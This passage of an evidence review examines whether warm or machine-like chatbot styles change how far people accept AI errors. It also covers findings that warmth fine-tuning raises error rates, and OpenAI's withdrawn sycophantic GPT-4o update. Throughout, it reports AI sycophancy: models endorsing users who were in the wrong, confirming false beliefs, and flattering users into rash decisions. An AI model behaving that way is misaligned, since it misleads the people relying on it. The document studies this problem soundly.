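Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tested trust with real money in a version of the Trust Game, which economists use to measure whether people will make themselves vulnerable to a partner. After the conversation, participants received 100 points that they could convert into a cash bonus, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot then chose how many to return.

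Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (d = 0.002, p = .969). An equivalence test ruled out a difference as large as 0.20 standard deviations in either direction, so the non-significant result doesn't just mean that the study was too small to find an effect of that size.

This is good evidence that human-likeness did not make people more generous towards the chatbot, but weaker evidence about whether they would believe what it told them. People who sent points were betting that the chatbot would share its gains, not that its answers were true. Participants were also told that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to send nothing, however pleasant the conversation, but could still have trusted the chatbot's advice about cooking rice.

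The questionnaire is more relevant because it measured whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either, but Brazilians reported more trust in more human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with human-like design but little sociability. These comparisons were exploratory and involved only about 100 people per version in each country, so they justify testing for cultural differences but don't prove them.

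An experiment on financial advice shows the opposite problem, in which people like an adviser that may be serving them badly. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 31 people act as investors with set preferences and discuss four stocks with each of two AI advisers. One had an extroverted, agreeable persona and the other a reserved, conscientious one. Participants then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared their rankings with an expert's.

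The average correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.12 after talking to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after talking to the conscientious one, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, with an average willingness of 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one (p = .005). Yazan and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that people trust a friendlier adviser more even when its guidance is worse.

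The evidence for that is weaker than the summary suggests. Emotional trust, meaning feeling content to rely on the adviser, was almost the same for both advisers in the full sample (5.15 and 5.04, p = .600). It was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among participants whose preferences both had understood reasonably well (5.24 and 4.71, p = .034). Takayanagi and colleagues also reported no significance test for the gap between 0.12 and 0.26. With 31 people ranking only four stocks each time, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

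The personas also changed the advice itself. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to emphasise a stock's strengths and overlook serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one was more balanced. If the extroverted adviser's users did choose worse stocks, they may have been responding sensibly to worse information. The two advisers also differed in how sure they sounded, as more than a fifth of the participants described the extroverted one as clear, assertive and cheerful and the conscientious one as less confident. Both ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even for 2024, and a stronger model might have mentioned the drawbacks and sounded just as cheerful.

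The useful finding for designers is that users can give higher satisfaction ratings to the persona that gives worse advice. The experiment is poor evidence that a warm tone makes people accept errors, because the personas differed in their advice as well as their tone.

### When the assistant argues for a position

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether style changed people's decisions when the substance stayed the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. The 407 participants decided whether to approve this budget and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts' assessment. The arguments were the same for everyone, but the assistant was either warm or neutral,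 and for some participants it explained the arguments using examples from their work, studies or hobbies.

In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor personal examples made a detectable difference to these decisions. The researchers also measured how much the assistant shifted people's confidence in the experts. By this measure, the neutral assistant without personal examples was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal examples made it less persuasive, while adding both brought its persuasiveness back up, but no higher than the original level.

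This seems to conflict with the same researchers' earlier finding that warmth made people agree with a chatbot more, but the tasks were quite different. In the first experiment, people chose between possible facts, and in the second they weighed arguments about a public budget, a question with no correct answer. Praise and emojis may seem harmless in a quiz but frivolous in a discussion of flooding, although the experiment did not test this explanation. The high rate of switching may also have hidden an effect of warmth on decisions, because if the arguments alone persuaded most people, there were few left who could be persuaded by warmth.

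The second experiment measured deference, not over-reliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant was right. It does show that an assistant can turn people against expert advice without being warm. The neutral assistant may simply have had good arguments, so this result doesn't necessarily support the displacement claim. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but found no sign that its tone affected decisions by changing that trust.

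The second experiment tested matching the AI's style to the individual, not warmth itself. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. The AI matched its manner to some participants' personalities, framed its arguments around others' circumstances and values, and did both or neither for the rest. The evidence and the recommended ranking stayed the same.

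Matching the AI's manner to each person did not reliably change people's rankings, although they noticed it. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Neither change detectably affected how trustworthy, intelligent or likeable people found the AI. The average effect of style matching could hide an effect of warmth, because matching presumably made the AI warmer for some people and cooler for others. Even so, an assistant that dropped its friendly manner but kept tailoring its arguments could remain just as influential.

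Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment on charitable giving in which an AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent people thought it was, but not how much they donated. From the questionnaires alone, personality would have seemed to affect people's decisions.

### How large and how certain is the effect?

The best direct estimate is still that a warm style roughly doubles the odds of accepting a wrong answer, but there are several reasons to expect the true effect to be smaller. One is that small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In the first experiment by Yazan and colleagues, an odds ratio had to be at least about 1.9 to be statistically significant. If the true odds ratio were 1.4, an experiment of that size could have found a significant increase only by overestimating it.

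Warmth was also a factor in nine statistical models of accuracy, agreement and checking, and its effect was significant in only one. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement, so the result did not come from an unplanned search. But the p-value was .030 and was not corrected for the number of tests, so the result needs replication.

The models also adjusted for answers that participants gave after seeing the chatbot, such as how much they trusted chatbots and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot they saw. If warmth changed those answers, adjusting for them would have removed part of its effect or otherwise distorted the estimate, so the true odds ratio could be higher or lower than 2.05. Most people who started the survey left when they learned that they would have to install a browser extension, and those who stayed may have been more comfortable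 with technology than the average user.

The effect appears much smaller in the trivia game. If players relied on the agent half the time, an increase of 1.7 percentage points would be an odds ratio of about 1.07. The flood-barrier experiment found no detectable effect on decisions. Neither study used planted errors, so they don't directly contradict the first experiment, but together they make it unlikely that warmth alone has a large effect in every setting.

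However, none of these experiments compared how many errors people accepted from a very warm assistant and a truly cold one, and that comparison could show a larger effect. They also didn't test a model trained to be warmer, which might also make more errors.

For someone using a fairly accurate assistant, either estimate means few extra mistakes. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 20 of every 1,000 questions, and a user accepts 8 of those errors when it is warm. She would accept about 5 from a neutral version if the odds ratio is 2.05, and between 7 and 8 if it is 1.07. Three extra errors in 1,000 questions may not matter much to one person, but they add up to a great many across hundreds of millions of users, and some will concern medicines or money.

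A larger experiment of the same kind could narrow this range. It would need about 1,500 people answering six questions each to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.4. Showing that warmth affects people's acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones would take even more people, because the difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect alone.

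## Does a neutral, machine-like presentation make people more careful?

Current evidence suggests that a neutral, machine-like presentation probably doesn't make people much more careful. In the best experiment on the question, a machine-like assistant influenced people about as strongly as a warm one. People who have just watched a video presenting language models as machines still agree with a model about as often as other people do, though they seem to get better at noticing when it contradicts itself. There is also little direct evidence for the displacement claim, that people will instead defer to the assistant because it seems objective. Most of the results in its favour concern how sincere, objective or intelligent people think an assistant is, not how they use its advice.

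### Sycophantic advice in two styles

The closest thing to a direct test is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They studied sycophancy about people's conduct, such as encouraging someone who is making another person wait out of spite. They first tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

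In the next experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read an AI's reply. The reply either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it, as the Reddit community had. It was also either warm, informal and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how much they were in the right and how willing they would be to make amends.

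Endorsement raised people's sense of being right by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale, or about 62%, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34 points, or about 28%. The assistant's style had no significant effect on either rating and did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues concluded that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to protect people from sycophancy.

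Because some participants received good advice and others bad advice, the experiment could have revealed either more caution or more deference. If the machine-like style had made people warier of everything they read, endorsement and disapproval would both have influenced them less, narrowing the gap between the two groups. If it had made people defer more, the gap would have widened. The gap did not detectably change in either direction.

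This shows that sycophancy still works in a machine-like style, but not that it works better. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of sycophancy on rightness was 1.75 to 2.39, and comparisons between styles are less precise. The effect could have been nearly half a point larger or smaller in the machine-like style, almost a quarter of its size, without the difference reaching statistical significance.

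The conflicts were also imaginary. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with an AI over eight turns. Sycophancy again made them feel more in the right, this time by about 25%, and less willing to make amends, by about 10%. Cheng and colleagues did not vary the AI's style in these conversations, so a friendly manner could still matter more when people talk at length about their own lives.

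### Source labels and perceived objectivity

If people defer to machines because machines seem objective, the same reply should influence them more when they think it comes from an AI. Cheng and colleagues tested this by showing the neutral, machine-like replies to another 801 people. Half believed a person had written the replies, and half believed an AI had.

People trusted the adviser more when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI, by 1.09 points for integrity and 0.56 for ability. But the label had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the AI's endorsement influenced them about as much as the supposed human's.

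Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found much the same with political arguments. In 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had generated the message, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI label, the shift was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (95% interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger).

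So if the AI label gave the arguments any extra authority, the effect was probably less than a point compared with the human label. But both labels described the source as an expert, which may have mattered more than whether it was human. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments. AI and human sources had similar effects on people's attitudes and behaviour, though AI was less effective at changing their intentions.

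Labels matter when they reveal something about the evidence itself. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that people were less likely to believe a post containing an AI-generated image if the image was labeled as AI-generated. The label was informative because an AI-generated picture of an event is not a record of it. By contrast, the quality of an argument about student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

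One result from the experiment with human and AI labels appears to support displacement. Sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, with an estimated additional effect of 0.72 on feeling in the right and −0.52 on willingness to make amends. Participants also often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". We would expect this if the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and unbiased, made people more receptive to flattery.

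But Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity and did not assign it at random, so it may be a result of people's reactions to the advice and not a cause. Suppose someone already thinks he was right to miss a friend's wedding. He may call a reply objective because it endorses what he did, or biased because it criticises him and he rejects the criticism. If people react this way, those who rate the adviser as objective will mostly be those who accepted its verdict, whichever way it went. Sycophancy will then seem to affect them more, even if perceived objectivity influenced no one.

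This experiment also used only machine-like replies, so it could not test whether a machine-like style makes an adviser seem more objective, which the displacement claim also requires.

### When praise makes agreement suspicious

A neutral tone could also increase deference by making agreement seem more sincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adapted its position to match the user's or kept presenting both sides. In each case, it either complimented the user and affirmed their points or was neutral and professional.

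| Average authenticity rating (1 to 7) | Chatbot agreed with the user | Chatbot presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was complimentary and more authentic when it was neutral. Some people who used the complimentary, agreeable version complained that it was insincere, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant who used the neutral version also noticed it agreeing with him, but attributed this to the strength of his arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

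Sun and Wang found no direct effect of this on trust. They inferred an indirect effect from a statistical model in which authenticity was the intermediate step. After talking to the neutral, agreeable chatbot, 72.9% of people kept or strengthened their original opinion, compared with 67.9% for the complimentary, agreeable one. With roughly 50 people in each group, the difference is two or three people. The comparison was also exploratory, and nobody's answer was right or wrong, so it provides little evidence about over-reliance.

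The much larger experiment by Cheng and colleagues offers some support for the idea. Sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the AI's integrity, and did so significantly more when the replies were neutral rather than warm, which matches the pattern in the authenticity ratings. But this extra trust did not detectably change how far people accepted the AI's flattering verdict on their behaviour.

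Effusive praise can alert people that an assistant is trying to please them. If the assistant stops praising a bad business plan but still endorses it, people lose that warning sign and may find it harder to tell that the assistant is trying to please them. This would differ somewhat from the displacement that most concerns designers, in which people defer to a neutral chatbot because they consider machines impartial.

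Warmth also had an effect in the opposite direction. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social presence (4.10 compared with 3.56), and people who felt that presence more strongly trusted the chatbot more. Removing the compliments may therefore lower trust in one way and raise it in another. If the two effects are similar in size, tone would appear to make no difference.

### Telling people that the model is a machine

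The best evidence that a machine-like presentation can help comes from changing how people think of language models, not how the models write. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, 604 people either watched a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then answered eight two-option factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta.

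Theta gave the wrong answer to half the questions. Half its answers also contradicted themselves, independently of whether they were correct. When asked whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, for example, Theta began one version of its answer with "yes" but later mentioned a complete ban on diving there. The wording of the answers did not depend on which video people had watched.

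Overall, the videos made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta. People agreed 75.1% of the time after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video, 76.6% after the companion video and 75.8% with no video. But people who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62% across all four groups, which implies about 64% for the other three.

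The machine group agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers, slightly more than the average of 85%, so they were not suspicious of Theta in general. Their sensitivity to the difference between consistent and contradictory answers (d′ in signal detection theory) was about 0.96, compared with about 0.65 for everyone else. Someone who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it about half the time, so the group's 57% agreement with contradictory answers suggests that they gave those answers little weight.

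However, Chen and colleagues designed the experiment so that contradictory answers were no more likely to be wrong than consistent ones, in order to separate contradiction from error. People who ignored contradictory answers therefore avoided some errors but also missed some correct answers, and the machine group still accepted most of the consistent answers, half of which were wrong. The experiment shows that people paid closer attention to a visible flaw, but not that they accepted fewer errors overall. In practice, an assistant's contradictory answers are probably wrong more often than its consistent ones, which would make the extra attention more useful.

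It is also unclear which part of the video helped. The video explained how language models generate text, so the benefit may have come from that explanation rather than from the word "machine". Dislike of the technology probably wasn't the cause, because in an earlier experiment with 470 people, those who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and were more confident about using them. A curt, machine-like tone would not teach users anything about how the assistant works, so there is little reason to expect it to have the same benefit.

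The companion video had the clearest effect on what people believed about language models, leading them to credit the models with more intellectual ability and more capacity for emotion. These two beliefs may have opposite effects on reliance. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their answers. People who considered ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for feelings such as happiness or guilt took it somewhat less often.

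That could explain why the companion video did not make people agree with Theta more. Displacement could also happen this way. If a machine-like style made an assistant seem less capable of feeling but just as intelligent, people might take more of its advice, at least on factual matters.

The evidence for this route is only correlational, because Colombatto and colleagues did not change what people believed about ChatGPT. The machine video also did not reliably reduce how much ability or feeling people attributed to language models, compared with no video. Most people already thought the models had hardly any feelings, so a more mechanical style may not lower their estimates much.

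Colombatto and colleagues also found a mismatch between what people said about trust and what they did. People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general but were no more likely to follow it. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was no more accurate than people's own first answers, yet people switched to it in 58% of disagreements. They followed it no less often in the second half of the task than in the first.

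### Warnings with and without "I"

Making an assistant less human-like can also mean removing the word "I", which might weaken a useful kind of warning. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of these people had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for others, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

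People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time. Agreement was significantly lower, at 74.8%, among people who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure". Among those who saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear", it was 77.6%, which was not significantly different from the group that saw none. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, so the experiment does not establish that first-person hedges reduce reliance more than impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues nonetheless concluded that first-person hedges have stronger effects.

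Comparing hedged and unhedged answers makes the advantage of "I" even less certain. Each question had only two options, so Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures also show how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 89.2% |
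| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 83.1% |

An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear") lowered acceptance of a wrong answer by about 15 points, and a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") lowered it by about 8. The first-person group still accepted fewer wrong answers overall, mainly because they were also less likely to accept wrong answers without a hedge. Repeated first-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal hedges made them warier of the particular answer.

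The reasons people gave fit this account. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely than those who saw impersonal ones to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's limitations (20.7% compared with 7.4%), and less likely to attribute it to a difficult question or conflicting information (41.3% compared with 51.5%). They were also less willing to use the system in future. These comparisons are exploratory, however, and the acceptance rates come from only four right answers and four wrong ones.

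Which hedge is better would depend on how reliably an assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong. If it hedged mainly in those cases, a warning about the particular answer would be more useful than one that lowered confidence in everything. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong. If an assistant's hedges were equally uninformative, general wariness might protect people better, though it would also lead them to reject some correct answers.

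How strongly an assistant expresses doubt probably matters more than whether it says "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time whether it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", and 92% of the time whether it began with "I'm completely sure it's" or "With high certainty it's". Replacing "I" with an impersonal phrase may do little harm if the doubt remains. Deleting the hedge to make the assistant sound more crisp and professional would probably do more harm.

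### How well the evidence supports displacement

The evidence is clearest against the idea that people defer more to advice simply because it comes from a machine. In the experiments on conflicts and on policies, an AI label did not make the same words more influential. The machine video also counts against displacement, since it did not increase overall agreement and made people less willing to accept contradictory answers. But these studies tested labels and descriptions rather than response styles, so they do not rule out displacement through tone.

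The authenticity ratings, the greater trust in sycophantic replies in a neutral style, and the correlation between perceived intelligence and advice-taking make displacement plausible, meaning that a neutral assistant may gain credibility in some ways as it loses it in others. None of these findings shows that a neutral style leads people to accept more bad advice, and the one large experiment that varied style and measured its effect on people's judgments found no such increase.

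Displacement predicts similar results for the two styles in that experiment, but so does the simpler explanation that tone hardly matters when the content of the advice is so persuasive. The experiment therefore cannot show which explanation is right. The hedging experiment cannot show this either, because it did not really compare a human-like assistant with a machine-like one. The AI did not seem more human with first-person hedges than with impersonal ones.

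Yazan and colleagues found that people accepted fewer errors from their neutral chatbot, which makes complete displacement less likely, at least for factual questions. But that chatbot still seemed fairly friendly, and one designed to sound like a machine might have done worse.

An experiment could test this by giving people the same answers, some of them wrong, in a warm version, a plain version and a deliberately machine-like version with clipped sentences and references to "the system". If, for example, people accepted 40% of the wrong answers from the warm version, 33% from the plain one and 38% from the machine-like one, then removing warmth would have helped, but adding machine-like features would have undone most of the benefit. People who had not used the answers should rate how objective each version seems, because agreeing with an assistant could make it seem more objective.

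## Does making a model warmer make it less accurate?

Training a language model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer, and the models then gave more wrong answers. A persona can therefore do harm even if its users are as careful as before. Yazan and colleagues' experiment could not have shown this, because their warm and neutral chatbots gave the same answers.

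### Making errors and accepting them

How often an assistant misleads people depends on its error rate as well as on their caution:

share of answers that are wrong and accepted = chance an answer is wrong × chance a user accepts a wrong answer

Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time and a user accepts 60% of its wrong answers. She then accepts a wrong answer on 12% of her questions. A warmer persona could raise that share by making her accept more errors, by making the assistant commit more, or both:

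| | User accepts 60% of wrong answers | User accepts 65% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong on 20% of questions | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Assistant wrong on 27.4% of questions | 16.4% | 17.8% |

The increase in the error rate from 20% to 27.4% matches the average that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, while the increase in acceptance from 60% to 65% is invented. A larger increase in acceptance would narrow the gap. If warmth doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer, as Yazan and colleagues estimated, acceptance would rise from 60% to 75%. With the error rate still at 20%, the user would then accept a wrong answer on 15% of her questions, slightly less than the 16.4% from the extra errors alone.

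The formula gives every error the same chance of acceptance, which is probably too simple. Many of the extra errors from a warm model confirm something false that the user has just said, and people readily accept what they already believe. If the user accepted 90% of the extra errors and 60% of the rest, she would accept a wrong answer on 18.7% of her questions, even if the friendly tone had no effect on her. Some of the harm would then be a failure to correct false beliefs she already held.

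### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues began with 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's responses to sound warmer while keeping the same facts and meaning. They then used the rewritten responses to train five models by supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns to imitate new examples. The models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o itself. The models' warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the researchers tested them after two passes.

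The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded, and human annotators checked a sample. Before the warmth training, the models were wrong on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the test. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

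Most models reply that coughing cannot stop a heart attack. In its summary of the paper, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a warm model that instead called it fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, described the situation or suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Some additions widened the gap between the warm and original models:

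| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases in error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describe particular models and conditions. The average effect on an ordinary question is smaller, but still large for models that were wrong on as few as 4% of questions in some tests.

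Developers could easily miss the problem because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were somewhat shorter, but that accounts for little of the increase in errors, which averaged 7.43 points before adjusting for length and 6.99 after.

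### Warmth or fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate whatever the style of the new examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same responses rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional, and trained three of the five models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

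This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the losses in those three models. But a cold style is not a neutral baseline, because learning to be direct and concise might itself improve accuracy. If it does, the gap between cold and warm models is larger than the loss caused by warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of them. One version kept ChatGPT's original responses, one made every response warm, and one matched the tone to the topic, so that a coding question got a direct answer and a personal problem got a warm one. Averaging their results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

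| | Original responses | Warm responses | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

The models lost about as much accuracy without a change in tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to training the models on long conversations and testing them on short factual questions.

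The two sets of results seem to contradict each other, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison only on their three largest models, and small models may forget more during fine-tuning, as their own smallest model did. Shi and colleagues also trained on about five times as many conversations in total, at twice the learning rate. Extra forgetting due to model size or heavier training could have hidden an effect of warmth.

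The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write free-form answers. A model that has to pick option A or B can't soften a correction or go along with a mistaken premise, so a multiple-choice test may miss much of warmth's effect.

Shi and colleagues' test of sycophancy could hardly have detected an increase either, because the three models already sided with the user's stated opinion at least 93% of the time before any fine-tuning. Their work is good evidence that warmth does not explain the whole loss of accuracy in small models. It is weaker evidence on whether a warm model is more likely to confirm a false belief, where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest effects.

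The role of emotion is also unsettled. Shi and colleagues found that adding emotional sentences to questions usually made medical reasoning worse, but not especially in warm models. Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29% before they trained it to be warm and from 53% to 49% afterward. Before that training, it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering the medical question.

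### Asking a model to be warm

A developer can also make a model warmer without fine-tuning by adding instructions to its system prompt, the text it receives before a conversation begins. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models, accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller than after fine-tuning and less consistent across models and tests. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, came when users stated false beliefs.

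Shi and colleagues compared several prompts. A plain prompt asked for accurate, concise answers without emotional language. A moderately warm one asked for concern and encouragement as well as accuracy, and a "closest friend" prompt asked for warmth in every reply without mentioning accuracy. Another allowed warmth but put accuracy first, and told the model never to agree with a wrong claim just to be kind. The accuracy figures below are averages of their results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the empathy scores come from an AI judge's ratings of replies to mental-health questions.

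| | Plain | Moderately warm | Closest friend | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | 76.9% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini: empathy (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | 65.2% | 65.2% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: empathy (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 4.04 | 4.67 | 3.78 |

The closest-friend prompt lowered accuracy by about 5 points in one model and 9 in the other. Forgetting cannot explain these drops, because a prompt doesn't retrain the model, so the results don't fit well with the paper's title. Part of GPT-4o-mini's drop may come from the scoring, since TriviaQA required an exact match and could mark a correct answer wrong if it was paraphrased in a chatty way.

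The moderately warm prompt made both models much more empathetic without lowering average accuracy on these three tests. It did lower accuracy elsewhere, with GPT-4o-mini's score in mathematics falling from 91.5% to 87.8%. The losses seem to come mainly from asking for warmth everywhere and saying nothing about accuracy. A designer who moved from the closest-friend prompt to the moderate one would regain most of the lost accuracy and keep much of the warmth.

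A persona's apparent effect can also depend on whether it is compared with other personas or with no persona. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, prompted 13 small models to play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and asked them to agree with thousands of opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, they agreed slightly less. But most characters agreed less often than the same model did with no character. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, agreed 36% of the time by default and only 5% on average in character. The opinions had no right answer, and software classified the replies by key words, so the results concern agreement, not accuracy.

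### Tone, content and later training

Even where warm examples reduced accuracy, friendly wording may not have been the cause. An earlier version of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the responses. These instructions required every fact to stay the same, but they also called for reassurance and for acknowledging and validating the user's feelings.

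Validating a user's feelings affects the content of a response as well as its tone. "I can see why that worries you", for example, implies that the worry is reasonable. A model trained on thousands of such responses may learn to approve of users' feelings and then extend that approval to their beliefs. If so, a model trained only to use contractions and a relaxed vocabulary might lose much less accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test validation and informal language separately, and they acknowledge that their warm and cold examples may differ in more than warmth.

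All five models in the study date from 2024, and companies train their assistants with more than a single round of fine-tuning. Later stages usually include preference training, in which the model learns to produce responses that people or automated judges rate highly. This could remove or worsen any problem that fine-tuning introduced.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied how these stages affect sycophancy. They used three measures of sycophancy to test three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

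In these models, sycophancy from the earlier training stages mostly persisted through the later ones. That makes it harder to dismiss Ibrahim and colleagues' results just because they used supervised fine-tuning. However, nobody had trained these models to be unusually warm, and a company can use later training specifically to reduce sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

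The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how the model learned from user feedback. During reinforcement learning, a model receives scores for its responses and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

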